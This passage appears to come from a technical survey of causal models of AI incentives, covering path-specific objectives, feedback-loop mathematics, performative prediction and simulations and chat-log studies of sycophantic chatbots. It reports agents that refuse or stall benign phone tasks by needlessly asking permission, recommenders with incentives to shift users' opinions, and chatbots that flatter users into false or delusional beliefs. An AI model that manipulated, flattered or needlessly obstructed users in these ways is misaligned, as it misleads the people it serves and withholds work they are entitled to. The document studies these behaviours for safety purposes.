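A developer could instead penalise any change in users' opinions, but that would give the system an incentive to stop users from changing their minds on their own. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive to change opinions or preserve them.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game in which a system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the system can push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person in and takes the short way. A system with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this system takes the short way, because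 it adapts to changes that have already happened.

They also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown, and users who clicked became more likely to return. Developers might be happy for such a system to win loyalty through good service, so only the users' preferences counted as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably making the recommendations less accurate or changing how loyalty developed.

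Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because exposure alone changed these users. An accurate recommender changed preferences faster by repeatedly showing people what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiments give some reason to doubt this, at least for simpler judgements, because people who worked with their network learned its bias even though it had no incentive to change anyone.

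The natural distribution is also hard to find. The most principled method is to simulate how people would change under a trusted default policy. A developer who can't do that can assume a rule for how opinions usually develop, or hold opinions fixed at their starting values, for example by having a recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a frozen model of its user. In the simulation, all three methods reduced drift by similar amounts.

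Experiments on people generally can't establish the required scores beyond a single time step. Calculating the scores requires knowing how someone would respond to one series of posts while holding the opinions that another series would have given them, and nobody can observe a person in both histories. The designer of a simulation can calculate this response because they control the equations. For real users, the developer has to rely on further assumptions or approximations. The approximations still remove the incentive if the opinions used for scoring don't depend on the system's action, but they may score the action's other effects wrongly.

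### What the diagram assumes

Any conclusion about incentives depends on whether the diagram's arrows are correct. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that a modeller has to know the causal relationships in advance, although some follow directly from the system's design. For example, a developer who chooses to reward clicks knows that there is an arrow from clicks to the reward. But whether a month of posts changes a person's politics is an empirical question, and a modeller who leaves out that arrow assumes that it doesn't.

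What the diagram shows also depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. A user's mood, habits and opinions can share one node or have one each. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If a developer removes the reward for changing opinions but keeps a reward for loyalty, and extreme users tend to be more loyal, the recommender may choose the same posts as before. The diagram will still show no incentive to change opinions if the modeller has drawn loyalty as a separate variable that opinions don't affect.

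*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates part of the drawing with an algorithm that takes a causal graph and a description of what is valuable, and adds the utility nodes. Each variable that contributes value of its own gets a utility node, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. A variable with no value of its own gets no utility node but can still matter through its effects, as the user's opinion does in the recommender example. Modellers still need to find the right causal graph before applying the algorithm.

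Language models can also draw the whole diagram themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had AI agents draw an influence diagram of each task before acting, consult it at each step and update it as they learned more. A program checked the diagrams for structural errors such as loops. An agent built on GPT-4o refused 47% of 4,050 risky coding tasks when it used a diagram, 31% when it had only a prompt about safety and 18% when it had neither.

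However, on low-risk phone tasks, agents built on two of the three models completed up to 14% fewer tasks when prompted to draw a diagram than with other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent more cautious, but not that the diagrams were correct, since a diagram without loops can still have the wrong arrows.

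Even a correct graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If extreme users clicked with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, extreme posts would earn 0.508 clicks and neutral posts 0.501. The graph would stay the same, but the gain from changing the user would fall from 0.28 to 0.007, which a real training process might never detect. The definition also refers to optimal policies, so it describes a mediocre recommender less well than one that has found the best way to get clicks.

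The path criterion also covers only one decision by one system, whereas a news assistant makes a new decision every morning. A modeller can treat the assistant's whole policy as a single decision, but then can't say which morning's choice an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, the modeller can examine one morning while holding the policy for all other mornings fixed. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the first complete graphical criterion for several decisions, but it concerns what a system gains by observing a variable, not by influencing one.

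*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to repeated decisions. A modeller can build a diagram for one period, join it to others and repeat it over time. The model can also include how a system forms its memories and how much weight it gives to the future, both of which may change from one period to the next. The framework covers only one decision-maker, and Benthall and Lujan leave models with several for later work.

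When more than one party adapts, the single-decision criterion can miss an incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a common training method with two components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward that actions bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no arrow runs from the state of the world to that score, so under the criterion, the actor has no incentive to control the state. Yet as the critic's scores come to match the real rewards, the actor behaves as if it were steering the world towards those rewards.

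The criterion misses this because it treats the critic's scoring rule as fixed, while in training that rule adapts to the results of the actor's choices. An overseer who revises their ratings after seeing the results of a system's advice is in a similar position. A diagram that treats the overseer's way of rating as fixed may therefore show no path from the system's effects to its reward, even though training creates one.

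## How can a causal model represent influence that runs both ways?

When an overseer's ratings change a system and the system's behaviour changes the ratings, the causes form a loop, which standard causal graphs don't allow. In a graph without loops, a modeller can start with the variables that have no causes, calculate their direct effects, and continue until every variable has exactly one value. If approval depends on agreeableness and agreeableness depends on approval, the modeller has no variable to start with. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, notes that the usual methods for factoring probabilities and calculating the effects of interventions also depend on the absence of loops.

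Deleting an arrow to break the loop can give a badly wrong answer. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) describes two agents, each of which lowers its output by half a point for every point of the other's output. Adding a point to the constant term in one agent's equation lowers the other's output by 0.67 points once both have adjusted. A graph without the arrows between the agents gives an effect of zero.

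A modeller can represent influence in both directions by unrolling the loop over time, or by keeping the cycle and using the equations to describe the loop's equilibrium.

### Unrolling the loop

Causes come before their effects, so a cycle between two variables is possible only if at least one of them covers several moments. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aspirin and headaches. Taking aspirin relieves a later headache, and having a headache is a reason to take aspirin. "Aspirin" and "headache" therefore cause each other when neither is tied to a time. With times added, the cycle becomes a chain in which aspirin at nine o'clock affects the headache at ten, which affects whether the person takes aspirin at eleven.

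Unrolling gives each variable a separate copy for every time step. Let $x$ be an assistant's agreeableness and $y$ the user's approval, with 0 as neutral for both. Users approve more of an agreeable assistant, and their approval makes the assistant more agreeable:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 1, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + 1.$$

Every arrow now runs from one step to the next, so the graph has no cycles and the standard methods work again.

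The graph also becomes large. With daily steps, two variables become 730 in a year, and an influence that takes several days to fade needs extra arrows. The modeller needs data on both variables at every step, which people outside the company often lack.

The choice of time step can also hide the loop. Suppose the equations above describe weekly steps, but the developer records both variables only once a fortnight. Substituting each equation into the other gives

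$$x_{t+2} = 0.4\,x_t + 1.5, \qquad y_{t+2} = 0.4\,y_t + 1.8.$$

Neither variable appears in the other's equation, so the fortnightly graph has no arrow between agreeableness and approval. The graph is correct for a one-week change in agreeableness, which affects approval one week later but not two weeks later. But a lasting change in agreeableness does affect approval, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the graph that agreeableness never does.

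In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) warn that a model with discrete time steps is a projection of a continuous process and can misrepresent its causal structure. They define causal graphs for the continuous process itself. These graphs allow cycles, and each variable in them is the whole history of a quantity. For someone who has only occasional measurements, *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) formalises how to drop time points from a model while keeping its causal meaning clear.

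### Keeping the cycle

The alternative is to remove the time steps and require both equations to hold at once:

$$x = 0.5y + 1, \qquad y = 0.8x + 1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.4x + 1.5$, so $x = 2.5$ and $y = 3$. This is an equilibrium, because a loop that starts at these values stays there. The table shows what happens when the loop starts at zero, both with these equations and with 1.5 in place of 0.5.

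| Step | $x$ (with 0.5) | $y$ (with 0.5) | $x$ (with 1.5) | $y$ (with 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 2.52 | 5.50 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 2.81 | 9.10 | 6.55 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 64.90 | 46.73 |

Suppose the developer of the original assistant fixes its agreeableness at 0, whatever users think of it. This replaces the first equation with $x = 0$ and leaves the second alone, so approval falls from 3 to 1. Fixing $x$ also stops approval from influencing agreeableness, so each point of agreeableness changes approval by 0.8, as in a one-way model with the same second equation. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that this holds for any such loop of two variables.

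Observation without intervention gives a different estimate of the assistant's effect on approval. Suppose there are many groups of users, each with its own assistant, and every feedback loop has settled. The groups and the assistants have lasting random differences, which are independent and of equal variance. An ordinary regression of approval on agreeableness across these groups gives a slope of 1.04 instead of 0.8. The slope is higher because groups that are easy to please have also made their assistants more agreeable, and the regression doesn't separate this influence from the assistant's effect.

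The equilibrium reading assumes that these random differences stay the same while the loop settles. If new, independent ones arrive at every step, the averages are still 2.5 and 3, but the correlation between agreeableness and approval at the same moment falls from 0.91 to zero. As Ni stresses, a modeller therefore has to specify how chance enters the loop over time as well as how the variables affect each other.

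### When the loop settles

With 1.5 in place of 0.5, the equations still have a solution, $x = -12.5$ and $y = -9$. But the table shows agreeableness and approval rising without limit, away from these values. The solution is an equilibrium that the process never reaches unless it starts there.

To see why, write the loop as $x = ay + c$ and $y = bx + d$. If $ab \neq 1$, it has exactly one solution, with

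$$x^* = \frac{c + ad}{1 - ab}.$$

In the step-by-step version, two steps take an influence once around the loop and give $x_{t+2} = ab\,x_t + ad + c$. The solution satisfies the same equation, $x^* = ab\,x^* + ad + c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$x_{t+2} - x^* = ab\,(x_t - x^*).$$

The product $ab$ is the loop's gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. After $n$ trips the factor is $(ab)^n$, which shrinks to zero only if the gain's absolute value is below 1. The original loop has a gain of 0.4, so each trip removes 60% of the remaining distance to equilibrium. The altered loop has a gain of 1.2, so each trip increases that distance by 20%.

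A modeller who solves the equations without checking the gain can get the direction of an effect wrong. In the altered loop, adding 1 to the constant in the agreeableness equation moves the solution from −12.5 to −17.5. A change that makes the assistant more agreeable at every step would therefore appear to make it less agreeable.

The gain can also be negative. Suppose a developer treats high approval as a sign of flattery and makes the assistant less agreeable, with $a = -1.5$ and $b = 0.8$. The gain is −1.2, so each round of corrections overshoots by more than the last. If the assistant and the users adjust continuously instead of in jumps, the same loop settles. Ni gives the general conditions for settling in terms of eigenvalues, the numbers by which a matrix of influences stretches or rotates disturbances. Every eigenvalue must be below 1 in size with discrete steps, but only its real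 part must be below 1 with continuous adjustment. The two conditions coincide for a reinforcing loop of two variables, so the loop with a gain of 1.2 would not settle even with continuous adjustment.

### Where cyclic equations come from

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive cyclic models from differential equations, which specify how fast each variable changes. For the assistant, these could be

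$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r_x(0.5y + 1 - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = r_y(0.8x + 1 - y),$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the speeds at which the assistant and the user adjust. At equilibrium nothing changes, so both rates are zero. Solving the first equation for $x$ and the second for $y$ gives back the original pair.

The modeller has to know which variable each equation determines. If the developer fixes $x$ at 0, the agreeableness equation no longer applies, and the approval equation gives $y = 1$. Removing the approval equation instead would wrongly give $y = -2$. Equilibrium data can't show which equation to remove. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, point out that a thermometer's reading equals the room's temperature whichever one causes the other.

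Mooij and colleagues call a system stable if it reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. They prove that if suitable stability conditions hold both with and without an intervention, a modeller can apply the intervention to either the differential equations or the equilibrium equations and get the same result. Weights joined by springs and slowed by friction meet the conditions, even if someone holds some of the weights in place. The standard model of predators and prey doesn't, because the two populations keep rising and falling.

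The equilibrium equations don't contain the speeds $r_x$ and $r_y$, so different dynamics can share one equilibrium. This also happens in the threshold model of rising standards, in which a person's standard moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the quality they see in each period. If quality stays constant, everyone's standard ends up equal to it on average. But after four periods, a person with $\lambda = 0.2$ has closed 59% of the gap, and one with $\lambda = 0.02$ has closed 8%. Measuring people's standards only after they had settled would not show how quickly they adapt.

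An equilibrium can also hide a mechanism. In Blom and colleagues' example, water runs into a bathtub at a constant rate and out through a drain. A wider drain lets water out faster at first, but the water level and pressure then fall until the outflow matches the inflow again. At equilibrium, the drain's width affects the water level but not the outflow. Blom and colleagues show that when a common algorithm for learning causal graphs from data is applied to such a system, it produces a graph with no straightforward causal meaning.

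### No solution, one or several

A model without cycles always has exactly one solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that a cyclic model may have none, one or several, and that an intervention can change which. One of their examples, without its random terms, is

$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + x_3, \qquad x_3 = -x_1.$$

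Suppose $x_1$ is an assistant's agreeableness, $x_2$ is its approval score, and $x_3$ is an auditor's correction to the score, which cancels any credit for agreeableness. The model's only solution sets all three to zero. Now suppose the auditor stops responding and always adds 1 point. The score must then both equal agreeableness and exceed it by 1, so the model has no solution. If the developer also fixes the score at 1, the model has a solution again, with agreeableness at 1.

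Limiting a variable's range can give the equations several solutions. If agreeableness in the runaway loop can't exceed 10, the loop starting from zero stops at $x = 10$ and $y = 9$. The equations still have the old solution at $x = -12.5$, so a modeller needs to know where the process started to tell which solution describes it.

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) gives a condition that rules out these problems. The equations must form a contraction, which means that the distance between any two sets of outputs is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the distance between their inputs. The model then has exactly one solution, and so does every part of it when the remaining variables are held constant. The original assistant loop is a contraction with a fraction of 0.8, the larger of its two coefficients.

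Saha and colleagues use this condition to answer counterfactual questions about individuals. Suppose one user's loop has settled at $x = 3$ and $y = 4$. What would have happened if the developer had halved the output of the agreeableness equation? The equations show that this user's approval is 0.6 points higher than the assistant's agreeableness would explain, while the assistant has no such difference. The method keeps these personal differences and solves the changed loop:

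$$x' = 0.5(0.5y' + 1), \qquad y' = 0.8x' + 1 + 0.6.$$

Agreeableness would have been 1.125 and approval 2.5. Unlike fixing $x$, this intervention leaves the loop in place and only weakens it.

Saha and colleagues prove that multiplying an equation by a number no larger than 1 in size, or adding a constant to it, always preserves the contraction. Larger multipliers need a new check. Doubling the agreeableness equation takes the loop outside the guarantee, even though the loop's gain is only 0.8 and it still settles. Tripling the equation raises the gain to 1.2, and the loop's values keep growing. The guarantee therefore excludes some loops that settle. It is also hard to apply to real systems because the contraction has to hold for all possible values, which Saha and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to check for a black-box simulator.

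### Is a cycle only missing time?

Kalinin objects to treating a cycle as simultaneous influence. In physical systems where influence takes time to travel, two variables can't cause each other at the same instant, so a cycle between them appears only because the modeller has left out time. Kalinin proposes causal differential equations, which keep time explicit and unroll into a graph without cycles. The equations can also describe interventions that a static model can't, such as holding a variable fixed for a week and then releasing it, or fixing how fast it changes.

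Mooij and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by arguing that a causal variable can be the value at which a process settles, rather than a measurement at one instant. A cyclic graph then shows how fixing some of these values changes the others. Kalinin accepts that cyclic models are legitimate for such values and limits the objection to cases where the changes over time are known and matter.

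This seems to leave little disagreement about human-AI loops. A user's approval and an assistant's agreeableness never affect each other instantaneously, so a cycle between them is always a summary of a process that unfolds over time. The summary is sound if the loop settles and the question is about where it settles, but it fails if the loop diverges or keeps oscillating.

### Choosing a representation for a human-AI loop

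An unrolled model is better when the answer depends on how long something lasts. In the earlier example of local-news and politics readers, turning a user towards politics became worthwhile only from the twelfth day, which an equilibrium model couldn't show. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days, probably long before any change in users' tastes would have settled. Retraining also provides a natural time step, so a developer who retrains monthly needs only twelve copies of each variable to model a year.

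An equilibrium model suits a feedback loop that settles much faster than anyone measures it. A user and an assistant may adjust to each other many times in one conversation, while the developer sees only a single rating at the end and so lacks the data to model every exchange. Mooij and colleagues recommend equilibrium models for snapshot data and dynamic models where time series are available.

The modeller should first look for evidence that the loop settles. On Chatbot Arena, voters' rejections of the same frozen models were still rising after more than a year, so an equilibrium model of their standards would have been wrong for that period. If the modeller has only snapshots, they can estimate the two coefficients, and therefore the gain, by running one experiment that changes agreeableness and another that changes approval.

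A single model can also combine the two approaches, using an equilibrium for the conversations within each month and a new time step at each retraining. This works only while the loop within each month keeps settling. Retraining can change the coefficients, so how each side reacts becomes part of a slower loop. If retraining raised the assistant's response to approval from 0.5 to 1.5, last month's equilibrium would no longer describe this month's conversations.

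## Does leaving out the return influence change the answer?

A model with influence in both directions needs more data and more assumptions than a one-way model, so it is worth building only if it gives a usefully different answer. A modeller can test whether it does by removing the return influence in two formal cases, a forecast that alters what it forecasts and a conversation between a user and a flattering chatbot.

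### A forecast that shifts its own target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave performative prediction its name and its basic definitions. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that result from deploying the model with those parameters. The model's performative risk is its average loss on these data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

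where the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on one data point $z$.

A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. The search for a stable model therefore takes the data as given, while the search for an optimal one accounts for each candidate's effect on the data.

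In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, each person has a feature $x$, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts $\frac12 + tx$, where the developer chooses $t$. The person's outcome is 1 with probability $\frac12 + mx + etx$, where $m$ is the feature's own effect on the outcome and $e$ is the strength of the prediction's effect.

Let $m = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$. A developer who ignores the shift chooses $t = 0.1$, which would be right if predictions had no effect. The model then predicts a 60% chance for people with $x = +1$, but the prediction itself raises their chance to 62%. Retraining on the new data moves $t$ to 0.12, then to 0.124, and eventually to 0.125, where predictions and outcomes match. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

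$$\mathrm{PR}(t) = 0.25 - 0.2t + 0.6t^2,$$

which is lowest at $t = 0.167$.

| Choice of $t$ | Prediction for $x = +1$ | Actual probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (ignores the shift) | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| 0.125 (stable) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| 0.167 (optimal) | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they push outcomes further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Performative risk measures only prediction error, so a model that minimizes it may be bad for the people whose outcomes it changes.

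In this example, leaving out the return influence raises the risk only slightly. Always predicting 50% has a risk of 0.25, and no model can reduce this by more than 0.0167. The model that ignores the shift achieves 84% of this reduction, and the stable model achieves 94%. For other values of $e$, ignoring the shift misses a share $4e^2$ of the possible reduction, which is 1% when $e = 0.05$ and 49% when $e = 0.35$.

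A developer can't detect the influence by checking whether predictions come true, because the stable model's predictions match the outcomes perfectly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a more serious case, in which a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die. Doctors switch the patient from life-saving treatment to supportive care, the patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct. Conversely, if a model predicts a high risk of readmission and this prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, the prediction counts as a mistake.

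### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's reaction is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. The theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive. Moving the parameters by some distance shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The shift is measured in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
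- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction as the parameters change.
- The loss is $\beta$-jointly smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which plays the same role as the loop gain in the previous section. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it geometrically. In the coin example, the factor is 0.2. A model trained without accounting for the shift is the result of the first step of this process, so the same factor limits how far it can be from the stable model.

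A second theorem limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one:

$$\lVert \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The limit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a developer who knows that people react weakly can retrain without ever modelling their reaction. The limit can also be very loose. With $t$ between 0 and 1, it is 0.4 in the coin example, while the actual distance is 0.042.

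If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Jumps like this occur in practice when an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that point.

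Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can still reach a form of stability by using a mixture of models. Their result applies to any no-regret learner, a method whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the models the learner has produced, no single alternative does appreciably better on the data that the mixture generates. This holds however people respond to predictions. In the example with the cutoff, retraining on all past data rather than just the latest produces models that hover around one half. The mixture of these models is stable, even though each one would change if retrained on the data it generates.

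The result is important because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable if people react strongly. Stability is still weaker than optimality, because it guarantees only that the predictions fit the world they helped create. A different model might have led to a world that was easier to predict or better in other ways.

The original distribution map also depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. It therefore can't represent Chatbot Arena's voters, whose standards rise over time. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far.

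### What retraining selects for

The 2020 convergence theorem covers only weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can recover useful information even when the model's influence is far stronger than everything else. His main assumption is that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is

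$$\alpha f^* + \beta h,$$

where $f^*$ is the video's quality, $h$ is the platform's prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two influences.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and a video's quality is worth 10 minutes but the first model predicts 2. People watch for 2.8 minutes on average, so the retrained model predicts 2.8, and the next one predicts 3.52. After 22 retrainings, the prediction is 9.2 minutes. It keeps approaching the right answer of 10, even though the platform's own predictions supply 90% of the influence on watch time. But with monthly retraining, reaching 9.2 takes nearly two years.

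If $\beta$ is 1 or more, plain retraining never converges to the signal. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1.5$ and a suitable penalty, the prediction for each video settles at a fifth of that video's quality, so the videos are still ranked in the right order.

A one-way model can rank videos in the wrong order if the influence is stronger for some than for others. Suppose people would watch one video for 3 minutes and another for 2 if the platform predicted zero for both. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, retraining settles at 6 minutes for the first and 10 for the second. A one-way model would rank the first video higher, even though people end up watching the second for longer. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, but the stable predictions then reflect the strength of the influence as well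 as quality.

The assumption that the signal doesn't depend on the model is also less plausible for overseers than for videos. If an assistant's summaries change its users' standards, how good a new summary seems to them depends partly on the summaries earlier models wrote.

Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of the influence using two retrainings. In the coin example, $t$ goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.12. The second change is 0.2 times the first, so $e = 0.2$, and the developer can use this to calculate the stable model without further retraining. But the same three values would appear if predictions had no effect and the feature's own effect had grown from 0.1 to 0.12 for some outside reason. Hardt notes that the method fails when conditions change over time. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by deploying different models to randomly chosen groups at the same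 time.

The same mathematics applies to language models that train on their own output. If each round's training data are 10% new human text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's distance from the human text shrinks by 10% a round and halves about every seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds new data in the same proportions each round, the distance eventually shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. Each halving then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect training in every round, so they leave out the sampling errors that can make real models deteriorate.

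### The flattering chatbot

In performative prediction, the return influence usually comes through retraining. It can also act within one conversation with a chatbot whose policy never changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who becomes confident of something false by talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with her. The user is an ideal Bayesian, so she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

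The conversation is about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
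3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability $\pi$, it flatters her by making whichever claim most strengthens her belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was a randomly chosen fact.

The user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the share of conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

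The arithmetic of one user's belief is simple. A fact that favours the falsehood is 3/5 likely if the falsehood is true and 2/5 likely if it isn't, so each such reply multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5. A reply that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 99% they are 99. Since

$$1.5^{11} \approx 86 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5^{12} \approx 130,$$

the user needs 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it.

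To find out whether the feedback matters, Chandra and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that, with probability $\pi$, makes a random claim unrelated to the user's opinion. This chatbot is just as free to invent evidence, but the user's beliefs no longer affect what she hears, so there is no return influence.

The rules give the chance that the next reply favours the falsehood. The table shows this chance for $\pi = 0.5$, for an honest chatbot, and for a chatbot that flatters using only true facts.

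| User's belief in the falsehood | Honest | Errs at random | Flatters | Flatters with true facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50% |

At the start of the conversation, the flattering chatbot and the one that errs at random are equally likely to mislead the user, so a tester who examined only first replies would find no difference between them. But once the user is more than 60% sure of the falsehood, the flattering chatbot is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it. This never happens with the chatbot that errs at random, however sure she is.

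This difference adds up over a conversation. If a conversation could continue indefinitely, the rules imply that the user would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood about 31% of the time with the flattering chatbot, 9% with the one that errs at random and 0.8% with the honest one. In their simulated 100-round conversations, Chandra and colleagues found that flattery caused significantly more of these failures than random error at every value of $\pi$ above zero. When every reply was flattery, half of users became convinced of the falsehood. A one-way model that included the chatbot's errors but not their dependence on the user would badly underestimate how often this happens.

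Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem. The truthful flatterer reports whichever of its two facts better supports the user's stated opinion. On the first reply, it favours the falsehood 40% of the time, the same as the honest chatbot. In an unlimited conversation, it would mislead the user about 6% of the time, roughly eight times as often as the honest one. In the simulation, it did significantly worse than the honest chatbot even at $\pi = 0.1$.

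Chandra and colleagues also considered a forewarned user, who knew that the chatbot might flatter and inferred from its replies both how often it did so and whether the claim was true. She was much less likely to become convinced of the falsehood, but still significantly more likely than with an honest chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of $\pi$, she was convinced less often because she could detect the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. Selective truth was harder for her to detect than invented evidence and misled her more often.

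Chandra and colleagues present the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist a flattering chatbot. This seems too strong, because their simulated user has no other source of information. A real person may reason less well but can ask a doctor or close the app. The simulation shows that flattery can convince a careful reasoner of a falsehood, but how often this happens in it depends on parameters that Chandra and colleagues chose as plausible rather than estimated from data on real users.

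### Evidence from real chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested a two-way model against a one-way model on 390,447 messages from real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had delusional episodes while using them. Where the chatbot's underlying model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if the message appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

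Their statistical model predicts each label from the earlier ones. It has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. Each endorsement adds to the influence along a path, and that influence then decays. The one-way version removes the path from chatbot to user, so the chatbot can echo the user's delusions but can't contribute to them.

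The two-way model fitted significantly better ($\chi^2 = 2988$ with 3 degrees of freedom), but with so many messages even a slight improvement in prediction can be highly significant. The gain is about 0.008 units of log-likelihood per user message, which means that the two-way model gave the observed labels about 0.8% more probability on average. A modeller who only wanted to predict the next message could therefore leave out the chatbot's influence with little loss of accuracy. That influence is needed for deciding whether to change the chatbot, because in the one-way model no change to the chatbot would help the user.

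A user's endorsement of a delusion had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. On average, the chatbot's effect multiplied the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion by about 1.5. The strongest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, with a half-life of 2.5 turns.

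Chandra's simulation has no such path, because its chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just stated. If the simulated user begins to doubt the falsehood, the chatbot immediately supports her doubts. Judging by the chat logs, a real chatbot may keep supporting the delusion for several more turns, which would make recovery harder than in the simulation.

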